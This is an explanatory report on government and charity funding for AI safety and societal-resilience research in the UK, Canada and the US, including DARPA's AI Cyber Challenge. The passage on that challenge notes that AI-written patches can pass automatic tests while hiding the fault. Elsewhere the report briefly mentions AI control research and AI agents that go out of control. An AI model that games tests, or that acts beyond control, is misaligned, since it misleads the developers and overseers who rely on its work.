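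The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI, as Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reported. They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related information threats played a part. (The Polish outlet DI gives a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, as one of the 15, but that recording dates from November 2023.)

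*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) divides the problem into three stages: people use AI to create misleading content, AI helps spread it, and chatbots repeat it to users who ask what is going on.

Events after the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024 provide examples of the first stage. False rumours spread that the suspect, a 17-year-old born in Wales, was a Muslim asylum seeker. Far-right groups used the rumours to organise protests, and riots followed in several parts of the country. People also circulated AI-generated images of white men chasing caricatured Muslims, and AI-generated songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer.

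AI can also mislead when the person using it means well. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, internet users ran blurred FBI photos of a suspect through AI tools that sharpen images. The tools often invented details and changed the man's face or shirt. Anyone who used the altered pictures to look for him might have accused a stranger.

The second stage often involves money. The website Channel3Now was first to publish a false name for the Southport suspect. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*, the researchers found that its owners had set it up through a service that advertised AI-generated content as a source of passive income. The same article cites research that counted about 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages. Fake accounts can then spread a story further. After a driver hit people at Liverpool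 FC's victory parade in 2025, Stockwell writes, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker, apparently to earn money from the attention. The other 60% presumably came from genuine accounts, so removing every fake one would have left most of the speculation in place.

At the third stage, the problem is how chatbots handle recent news. A language model learns from text written before its training ended, which includes nothing about an attack that happened an hour ago. The chatbot has to search the web, where it may find a viral falsehood and repeat it with confidence. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, described old footage of an airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also called a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest fake, a claim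 that was viewed two million times.

CETaS also studied the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that most of the AI-generated material exaggerated one side's military strength. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes that received more than six million views. Israel's foreign minister shared an AI-generated video of a precise strike on the gates of Tehran's Evin prison, although the real attack killed civilians and did much wider damage. Both officials posted under their own names, so a search for anonymous bots would not find these posts.

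### How strong the evidence is

The 15 cases show that AI-generated content now appears in many kinds of crisis, but they are much weaker evidence of how much harm the AI added. The count leaves out crises in which AI played no part, and AI's role in the others ranges from a few cartoons to a false report that millions of people believed. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the spread of rumours in the Southport case on the lack of official information about the suspect, and people could have made up a false name and organised a riot without AI.

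Stockwell cites one attempt at a comparison, which found that during the Southport riots, xenophobic AI material with a violent storyline was three times as likely to be viewed as content made without AI. This suggests that the AI material reached a large audience. But violent content may attract more views however people make it, so the use of AI may not explain the whole difference. The figure also does not show whether any viewer went on to riot.

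Evidence from elections is also a reason for caution. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Stockwell told reporters that only about 4–5% of the disinformation around the 2024 European elections came from AI tools, and that CETaS had no evidence that AI had directly influenced a result. A crisis may be more dangerous than an election because people act within hours, before anyone can check the facts. That is a reasonable argument for studying crises separately, but testing it requires data on what people did after they saw the false content.

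Stockwell also describes ways AI could help. The Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool (SMART), which classifies posts during live incidents, showed how fast the Southport rumours spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. DebunkBot is a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories. In a trial with 2,000 believers, conversations with it reduced their confidence in a theory by 20%, and some of the effects lasted up to two months.

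Other researchers built both tools, so neither is a product of this grant. DebunkBot also relies on extensive knowledge of existing theories, and in the first hours after an attack it may have few reliable facts to use in its arguments. The trial did not test this problem. Chatbots such as Grok fail for much the same reason.

### Recommendations and use

The report's main recommendation was a government plan for crises in which AI spreads falsehoods. Officials would monitor agreed indicators, intervene when these crossed set thresholds, and have formal arrangements for exchanging data with AI companies. According to Horton, the researchers also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to set up channels for companies to warn one another about threats.

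For chatbots, they propose a pop-up warning that answers about an unfolding incident may be wrong. This would be cheap and would not require a better model. It could fail if users learn to click it away, so it would make sense for companies to test it first. Stockwell acknowledges that such responses need more research, and points to services that people can consult inside an app they already use. In Taiwan, the messaging app LINE has a chatbot that compares links with previously checked claims and lets users send unfamiliar ones to human fact-checkers. It handled more than 230,000 submissions on possible health disinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. That shows people will use such a service, but not how many changed their minds.

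DI's *AI kontra dezinformacja* reports that AISI funded the study, and Stockwell told Meta's Oversight Board that the project was part of the systemic safety programme. His *Riot Starter* article presents many of the same cases but doesn't mention the grant, so anyone counting the programme's outputs by searching for AISI's name would miss it.

There is less to report on how the research was used. CETaS sent evidence to the Oversight Board in November 2025, and officials, charities and academics discussed the findings at the British Embassy in Warsaw on 27 February 2026. The researchers also asked Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to look at the profits from AI-driven disinformation in a planned summer consultation on fraudulent advertising. These steps brought the research to people who could act on it, but they do not show that Meta, Ofcom or the government adopted any of the recommendations.

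The study did much of what AISI had asked of seed projects. The call covered research that identified weaknesses in society, gathered new data, or proposed and tested responses. The Turing team did the first two and proposed responses, but apart from the simulation there is little sign that it tested any. It also identified subjects for further work: how terrorists might use chatbots to plan attacks, how AI could help correct false claims during a crisis, and how to stop people planting falsehoods in AI training data.

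### Incidents, hazardous sites and clinics

AISI's announcement gives the other projects' aims but not their findings, because they were only starting. AISI staff should know more, since grantees had to present work in progress at regular meetings. Twelve-month projects would end in about April 2026, counting from the announcement, and academic papers can take many more months to appear.

At Nottingham, Macrae set out to develop a regular process for investigating AI incidents and learning from them. This could make studies like the Turing Institute's easier, since Stockwell and his colleagues had to identify their 15 crises themselves. Macrae's *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, which predates the grant, looks at what AI governance should learn from air crash investigators, who are nicknamed "tin kickers".

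Aviation investigators try to find out why an accident happened, not whom to punish, and they publish recommendations for the whole industry. Copying this for AI would be difficult. AI failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash. In one of Macrae's examples, a biased diagnostic system affects the care of many patients, but a doctor who sees only a few of them may notice nothing unusual. Investigators would need a way to spot the pattern across hospitals, and access to records that an AI company might prefer to keep private. A useful result from the project would be a procedure that deals with both problems, preferably one tested on a real incident.

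SAFEHAZ could influence practice more directly than most of the projects because the Health and Safety Executive, which leads it, is a regulator whose staff could put the findings into guidance for the sites they inspect. One question in the funding call was what fail-safes and contingency plans should look like when AI fails, which matters a great deal at a chemical plant. Suppose an AI system decides which valves engineers should check each week. A simple fail-safe would be a maximum time between checks that applies whatever the AI recommends. The plant would lose some of the savings from AI, but a mistaken prediction could no longer leave a valve unchecked for years.

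CLIO (Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight) is about healthcare, the sector AISI used in its example problem statement. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Newton's Tree, the company in charge, would learn most by watching clinicians at work. If a model drafts letters to patients, for instance, the company could count the model's errors and how many of them the doctor catches before the letter goes out. A hospital needs both numbers, because a fairly accurate model may be more dangerous than a poor one if doctors stop reading its drafts.

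Neff's WAIS project studies what people need to counter AI risks at work. The training for union workers that AISI mentions apparently came from this project. Workers are often the first to notice when a new system goes wrong, and a union can pass a warning from one workplace to others that use the same software. If the training works, employers will probably receive more reports of AI problems at first, which might look bad even though the systems have not become worse.

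PRIV-LOC deals with vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. A stalker could give one a holiday photo and ask where the person is staying. Deleting the location data that a phone may attach to a photo does not protect against a model that recognises the shape of a street sign or the style of a roof.

The project's title refers to both assessing and reducing this risk, and AISI describes the planned solutions as sociotechnical. Developers could train their models to refuse such requests, but a stalker could switch to a model without that restriction, and refusals would also hinder investigators looking for a missing child. A social network could instead warn users before they post a photo that reveals their location. This would help regardless of which model the stalker uses, but only with photos not yet shared.

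## What the UK institute funded next

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) meant its first twenty grants to lead to larger ones. In May 2024 it promised to invite later bids for "more substantial proposals", and it repeated the plan in the October call. About £4.5 million of the original £8.5 million was left for these larger grants.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have opened a second phase. In April 2026 its grants page still listed the application window as closed and the 20 projects as in progress, with no mention of another round. This is limited evidence, because the text was probably many months old: it still invited people to a webinar on 12 June 2025. But the government's announcements of AISI's later funds do not mention a second phase either.

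AISI does not seem to have publicly cancelled the plan. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, its 2025 guidance for a different fund, still uses the name "Systemic Safety Phase 1". Officials may have expected a second phase at the time, or they may only have kept the old label.

It is also unclear what happened to the £4.5 million. The pledged money had not been assigned to recipients, so the department could have spent it on something else or never released it. It may have gone into the Challenge Fund, a £5 million scheme that AISI opened in March 2025 and whose subjects included resilience. The sums are close and the subjects overlap, but AISI has not described one as the successor of the other. The department's accounts or an answer to a parliamentary question might show where the money went.

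A pause after phase one would have made sense. If AISI meant to wait for results from the first projects, it could hardly have opened a second phase before mid-2026. But the Challenge Fund opened before AISI had named the 20 winners, so their findings cannot have shaped it.

### The change of name and mandate

In February 2025, while applicants for the systemic safety grants were waiting for results, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

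The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the exclusion of bias. The objection matters for systemic safety because bias often causes harm through the way an institution uses a system. Suppose a council buys software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks, and the software selects disabled claimants too often. Thousands of people may lose money for months while they appeal. The systemic programme was set up to study harms like this, which come from AI deployed in public institutions, even though they would not be called security threats.

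The narrower mandate has a reasonable defence. Few public bodies can test the most capable models before release, so AISI may do more good by using that access to study dangers that other bodies cannot examine. Other regulators already deal with discrimination and data protection.

AISI continued to work on more than national security after it was renamed. It went ahead with the systemic grants, including the study of AI in local government decisions, and later made emotional dependence on chatbots a research priority. The effect of the renaming on its grant-making is easier to see in the funds it designed afterwards.

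### The Challenge Fund

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented the Challenge Fund as part of AISI's "renewed security focus". Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000. This was not the promised round of larger awards, since the upper limit was the same as for the seed grants.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* describes four areas: safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems (ways to stop a system from doing damage even if it tries to), alignment, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Three of the four mostly concern the AI itself, whereas the earlier systemic call was entirely about work outside the model.

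The systemic grants were open to companies but required a lead in the UK, whereas the Challenge Fund was open to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. Newton's Tree, the company that won a systemic grant for its clinical project, would apparently not have qualified for the Challenge Fund.

Applicants began with a short expression of interest, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) aimed to assess within two to four weeks. A member of AISI's staff, called a research sponsor, then spent about two weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its full application. A decision was due within another four weeks. This process is quicker than a national competition with a panel, and the research is more likely to be useful to AISI. However, a sponsor who has spent two weeks on a proposal may find it hard to judge it impartially. The process also suits ideas that AISI staff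 already find interesting, whereas the systemic call was meant to find ideas they had missed.

At first the fund paid grantees only when they had finished their projects. After complaints about cash flow, the AI Security Institute (AISI) switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The change matters most to small organisations. A charity with three employees cannot pay them for a year while it waits for a grant, although under the new system it must still find the first month's wages. AISI also issued guidance on costs because many applicants had found the budget rules confusing.

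The fund received just over a hundred applications in its first three months, while the systemic call had drawn more than 300 in six weeks. The original payment terms may have deterred applicants. Applicants also had less reason to hurry because the fund had no early deadline, so the two figures are an imperfect comparison of interest. The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts.

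The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. That meant the end of May 2025 if counted from the launch, though UKAuthority understood it as 12 weeks from each submission. AISI's June update covered applications and payments but did not name any winners, and AISI does not seem to have published a list since. The full £5 million would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum, but people outside the institute cannot tell how many it funded or how much it spent.

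The amount that went to societal resilience is therefore unknown too. AISI did not set equal quotas for the four areas, so the figure could be anything from nothing to several million pounds. An equal split would have given resilience £1.25 million, less than a third of the phase one budget.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for alignment research. Most of that research falls outside systemic safety, but the programme's size makes it relevant here. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million and AISI had announced 60 awards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the awards used the whole £27 million, they averaged about £450,000 a project, more than twice the most that a systemic safety project could receive.

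| | Systemic grants, phase one | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Budget | £4 million | £5 million | £27 million, including partners' money |
| Size of grants | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 100 in three months | More than 800 |
| Awards | 20 | No public list | 60 |

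The partners include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added by February. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not give the other partners' contributions or the amount that came from AISI's own budget. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes a cash value for the computing that the project offers grantees.

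The stated rule is that donors do not influence which projects receive grants. The timing is consistent with this in OpenAI's case, because AISI announced the company's contribution together with the finished list of winners. But the rule does not stop donors from shaping research through the subjects they choose to fund. If a company pays for alignment grants but not for studies of AI in hospitals or courts, the amount of alignment research increases while the amount of research on those other subjects stays the same.

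The advisers' role deserves more explanation than AISI has given. According to the government, an expert advisory board leads the project, and Yoshua Bengio is a member. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won one of the grants. Expert reviewers and a separate "moderation board" assessed the full applications, and there is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. AISI's announcement of the awards does not mention the connection or explain how the institute handled it.

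AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, and a March copy of its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By 13 August, AISI had changed the notice on *The Alignment Project* to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change. The model-focused programme therefore also stopped after one round, at least for that year.

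### The Societal Resilience team

AISI also has staff of its own who study how AI affects society. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how people use the most capable AI systems and advises the government on the risks. It also makes grants through the Challenge Fund. The AI Security Institute gives the team four priorities:

- critical overreliance, for example when a power grid's operators can no longer manage without AI
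- emotional dependence on AI companions and similar products, especially among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in the financial system, for example when many AI agents react to the same event by selling

Two of these come almost directly from the systemic call, which had headings on over-reliance and finance but none on emotional dependence. The list is much shorter than the call's 15 headings. AISI is still interested in work, education, healthcare, justice and the spread of information, but as subjects to monitor rather than priorities.

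The team first finds out where people use AI, including uses that their employers have not approved. It then studies who is most at risk, develops indicators to track the danger over time, and tests possible remedies. For fraud, it might test how well current models can write a convincing message from a bank, then run an experiment to see which warnings make people stop before they pay. Testing the models requires skill in getting the most out of them, which AISI has from its testing work, while the experiment requires social scientists, and few university departments have both.

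An in-house team can also change direction within weeks and see official information that the government would not give to an outsider. But it works for the government it advises, so ministers could play down or delay a finding that an AI service they favoured was making people dangerously dependent. University researchers with systemic grants had a duty to share their findings, and they do not report to ministers. Outside grants also support researchers who may still be working on the subject after a minister has lost interest.

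### Did the money move from society to models?

Judging by its grant totals, AISI seems to have shifted its focus from societal resilience towards alignment. It put up to £4 million into research on AI in society, then ran a fund in which resilience was one of four areas, and then led a £27 million alignment programme. The promised second phase of the systemic safety grants, which would have more than doubled their budget, has not appeared.

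But the £27 million is a poor measure of the government's priorities, since much of it came from companies, charities and other countries. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's £5.6 million was never available for British studies of hospital software. Without a figure for AISI's own contribution, it is unclear whether the institute moved money away from systemic research or attracted new money for something else. A few of the alignment grants also cover more than the models themselves. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for instance, are using economics to design institutions and rules around AI systems already in use. The alignment grants missed their second round too, which would be odd if AISI had simply come to prefer research on models to research on society.

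The other explanation is that resilience work moved inside the institute. AISI did not abandon the subject, since it has a Societal Resilience team whose priorities partly match the old call. It is harder to judge whether the team replaced the missing grants, because AISI has not published the team's budget or size. A team of five would cost far less than £4.5 million over two years, while a team of thirty could cost more.

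The 2026 Budget suggests a wider shift from grants for outside researchers to government-run institutions. AISI is to receive an extra £120 million, which HM Treasury says is for testing, research and technical standards, with no mention of grants. The missing £4.5 million is less than 4% of that, so a lack of money could not have been holding back phase two by then.

Other public bodies are taking on subjects that the systemic call raised. The AI Economics Institute will get £23 million over three years to study AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards. The Treasury has also assigned £165 million to a biosecurity initiative and £70 million to a centre that will look for software weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI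 agents go out of control.

These are pledges, and most concern security in the ordinary sense. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called for a "whole-society approach to resilience" in a speech on 12 October 2026. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports the speech alongside measures that mainly cover cyber defence, legal protections and serious incidents with autonomous AI. The systemic call included insurance for AI risks, evidence on how AI affects learning, and training for judges who face fake evidence, but none of these clearly fits into the new package.

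On this evidence, "from society to models" describes the change in AISI's grants fairly well, but not what happened in the rest of government. Ministers put more money into protecting society from AI, but gave most of it to their own institutions and to work on threats that security officials already recognise. The open search for risks that nobody had yet ranked stopped after one round.

This affected the phase-one teams most directly. For example, a team that finished in spring 2026 with a promising way to investigate AI accidents would have had no AISI grant scheme to apply to. The Challenge Fund had closed the previous August, and the Alignment Project covered a different subject and did not reopen that summer. The team could still apply to UKRI's ordinary competitions, but it would have to compete there with every other kind of research for the larger grant that its seed funding was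 supposed to prepare it for.

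## Government programmes in Canada and the United States

Unlike AISI, Canada offered small grants and larger team awards in a single programme, and put an outside research organisation in charge of it. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA instead ran a competition and paid the teams whose software best performed the task it set.

### Canada's small grants and team projects

The Canadian government announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. Brooks reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) that it announced a research programme at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, on the same day. CIFAR is a charity supported by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. The government put $50 million into the institute (all Canadian sums are in Canadian dollars). CIFAR puts the federal contribution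 to its research programme at $27 million, and the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists the agreement.

CIFAR describes the research as "investigator-led", meaning researchers propose their own questions, but the programme's co-directors set some limits. As Lowey reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025), they wanted to start with known current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people might threaten humanity's survival. They also wanted safety research to proceed alongside the adoption of AI. CIFAR's argument for this, which resembles Peter Kyle's in Britain, is that many Canadian businesses avoid AI because they doubt it is safe.

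The small awards, called Catalyst Grants, are for exploratory work. In June 2025, ten projects each received $100,000 for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Each grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, so most of the money probably went on wages.

The larger awards go to teams called Solution Networks, which must develop something people can use. CIFAR chose the first two in November 2025 and gave each $700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). It also made four grants of $165,000 through the British-led Alignment Project (CIFAR, 2026), which brought the programme to sixteen projects by February 2026. In March the programme awarded more than $1 million for work on sociotechnical problems (CIFAR, 2026, *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada*).

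These awards total just over $4 million, about 15% of the $27 million. The rest may be for later calls, staff and computing, but these announcements do not account for it.

One of the two Solution Networks studies Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often mistake it for toxic or offensive language, so a social media platform that moderates posts with such a model may delete harmless ones. The team plans to write the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin and release them with tools for reducing the bias. AISI had excluded bias from its mandate nine months earlier. The project might also have been ineligible under the British rules because it partly aims to improve the models themselves.

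### Fake evidence in court

The other network, Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content, works on a problem that AISI had listed under its legal heading. Forging evidence used to take a lot of time and money, but a person in a custody dispute can now use a phone and a free program to make a video of something that never happened. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, the project's co-director, told Brooks that people can now forge evidence "at scale and at convenience".

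Many people cannot afford to hire an expert to examine a suspicious video. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* adds that courts already have heavy caseloads and that general-purpose detection tools do not fit legal procedures. In *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026), the other director, Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School, says that judges are "in a battle unarmed".

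The project also covers court documents that cite cases invented by a chatbot, which have been the more visible problem so far. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* counts more than 350 American cases in which people representing themselves cited material that did not exist, and more than 200 in which legal professionals did. CivAI knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence.

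Bagheri and Grossman started with four colleagues: Karen Eltis at Ottawa, Jacquelyn Burkell at Western, Vered Shwartz at British Columbia and Yuntian Deng at Waterloo. Mathias Lécuyer, also at British Columbia, has since joined them. They promised a free, open-source tool for anyone in the court system, including people without a lawyer. The tool is meant to support human judgement and show when its output is uncertain.

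Grossman told CFJC Today (*Real or fake?*) that two years is enough for a "minimum viable product" but not a permanent solution, because the fakes keep improving. The team will need other funding once the grant ends. She thinks even a tool that catches only amateur fakes would be a big improvement for family courts.

### What the courts team had produced by late 2026

In June 2026 the team released a toolkit for comparing detectors of AI-generated text, audio and images (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026, *DetectZoo*). They built it because detectors run on incompatible software and their developers test them in different ways, which makes it hard to tell which works best.

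The team then built a set of test images for courts, which McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, a paper for a conference in November 2026. The set contains 720 genuine and 785 fake images that resemble surveillance footage, dashcam stills and ordinary phone photos. The researchers made most of the fakes by sending a commercial image generator a single written request for each, as a person without special skills might. They changed the weather, lighting or crowd in 349 images, and added, removed or altered one important detail in 301, such as the colour of a traffic light or the damage to a car. They made the other 135 from scratch.

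The small edits matter because most earlier test sets contain faces or wholly artificial pictures. In a dispute about a car crash, for example, a photo may be genuine except for the traffic light.

McConvey and colleagues ran four existing detectors on the images. The best one caught 47% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 22% of the genuine photos. If a court received 1,000 photos, 100 of them fake, this detector would catch 47 fakes and wrongly flag about 200 genuine photos, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be wrong. A court could set it to flag fewer photos, but it would then miss more fakes. Given one fake and one genuine photo, it would rate the fake as more suspicious only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It detected none of the edits that the researchers had refined by hand in Photoshop.

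False alarms are especially harmful here because people can already dismiss genuine evidence by claiming that AI made it. A tool that often labels real photos as AI-generated would make those claims more believable.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Can You Trust What You See?*, which tested general AI models that can interpret images on 200 genuine and 1,200 artificial evidence photos. The models never called a genuine photo fake, but on average they spotted only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators. A warning from such a model would therefore be useful evidence that a photo is fake, but the lack of a warning would be almost no evidence that it is genuine. Tan and colleagues want courts to combine AI screening with trained human reviewers and with records of where an image came from.

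The Canadian team has measured the problem well, and others can use its images and software. The tool for courts does not appear to have been released, and there is no sign that a court has tried a version of it, but it is not late because the grant should run until about November 2027. The results suggest that the original plan will be harder to carry out. The team cannot simply add a user-friendly interface to an existing detector, and a better detector may be out of date soon after the grant ends.

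### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research. Competitors had to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in open-source programs, which anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and water companies rely on such programs, but volunteers with little time often maintain them.

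Seven of 42 teams got through a semifinal in August 2024, and the final took place a year later. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in detail. The seven systems worked for about 143 hours, without any human help, on 53 tasks based on real programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code, most of them written specially so that an AI model could not have seen the answers in its training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models (in US dollars, like all the sums from here on).

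The organisers based the points on how much time a submission would save a software developer:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists, such as an input that crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that repairs the flaw without breaking the program | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on whether a reported flaw is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the proof, patch and report for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

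The sooner a proof, patch or verdict was submitted, the higher it scored within its range. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a paper by one of the finalists, gives the score as the maximum multiplied by 0.5 + (time left ÷ twice the time allowed). A patch, worth at most 6 points, would earn 6 × 0.75, or 4.5 points, if submitted halfway through the time allowed.

The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by a factor for accuracy. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were. This allowed for some failed experiments but discouraged teams from sending developers large numbers of bad reports.

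Before the organisers applied the penalty, the company Theori had more points than Trail of Bits. After it, Theori finished 8.7 points behind, in third place, and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

### The final results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The article also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Some reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

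In the semifinal, the teams found 37% and repaired 25%. Their systems clearly improved, but the figures overstate how much, because the final had different tasks and far larger computing budgets.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste gives a count of 27, made after outside engineers had reproduced the problems. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the flaws to the programs' developers. She adds that some of the 27 were not security problems. For example, the developers of one program warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a document, so a crash there did not count as a security problem.

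DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a task, so $152 is not the full cost of repairing a flaw. The same slides list total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. This figure is too high for a single system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws at once. Neither figure includes salaries for the two years it took to build the systems.

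Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The three prizes in the final totalled $8.5 million, as DARPA (2025) had advertised. DARPA (2024) put the total for the whole competition at $29.5 million, though Woeste puts it at $30.5 million. Teams received much of this money before the final. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that each finalist had already received $2 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each gave $350,000 in model credits.

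Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of those from Trail of Bits were wrong, and these were two of the more accurate teams. People still have to read the patches because a bad one can pass every automatic test. For instance, if a program gets stuck in an endless loop, an AI system may stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds, which hides the fault and may cut off legitimate work. Many of the study's authors come from the competing teams and the organisers, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for it, but these findings are unfavourable to its sponsors.

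### Use after the competition

Teams had to release their systems as open source to accept the prizes. Four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real-world software.

By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 for each flaw, and the other $570,000 went unclaimed. Some of the systems now have a permanent home at the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. One of them, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to Woeste. Developers have confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36. (The counts probably overlap with DARPA's 83, so they should not be added together.)

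Other people's software is now safer as a result, so this is an outcome and not just an output. Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower to adopt the systems. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some trusted their own staff to find the flaws, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has done better with medical devices, where it works with the US health department, but it had to build a new system. Cost is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that the competition systems ran on large groups of cloud computers, while a volunteer developer may have one laptop.

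Some of the 83 flaws might also have been found without DARPA's competition. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that is very good at finding software flaws. DARPA's money may have mattered most for making the tools free and for paying people to check and report the flaws the tools found.

### What a prize can measure

In a competition like DARPA's, every entrant takes the same test with the same budget. The organisers know the answers, so they can count the planted flaws that everyone missed, in this case nine. Research grants can rarely be assessed this way. Each of the twenty British projects had its own question, so nobody can say whether the study of wearable devices did better than the one on judges. The Turing Institute's researchers identified 15 AI-related crises, but nobody knows how many they missed.

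A team's score doesn't show why it won. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explained most of the gap between the finalists. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing, which probably crashed two of the leading entries. The researchers estimate that a system using ordinary methods would have finished in the top three if it had kept running. This finding is useful to anyone who wants dependable software, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which research ideas were best. A grant can pay for the slower experiments needed to separate the effects of reliability from those of the research ideas.

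Some other resilience problems would suit a prize. A funder could test teams' detectors on a hidden set of genuine and fake photos, and deduct points for each genuine photo flagged as fake. The photos would have to be new, because entrants could train their detectors on published ones. Such a contest could produce a better detector for Canadian courts, but it could not settle how much weight a judge should give to the detector's warning, or what a person without a lawyer should be able to do about a false one, because those questions involve fairness as well as accuracy.

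Other problems are too slow or too dangerous to test in this way. The effect of AI tutors on children's learning may take years to appear, and by then the tutors will have changed. Researchers cannot start a riot to test which government warning calms it best, though a drill can test parts of the response. Emotional dependence on chatbots is hard to score because a measure such as hours of use does not distinguish a lonely person who benefits from the conversations from one who is withdrawing from friends.

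Adoption is difficult too. DARPA could pay teams for each flaw they found in real software, but whether a hospital installs the repair depends on its managers, suppliers and regulators, who were not part of the competition. A funder also has to know which problem it wants solved before it can write scoring rules, and AISI did not know this in 2024.

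## The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any public programme described so far, because it owns about 26% of OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company.

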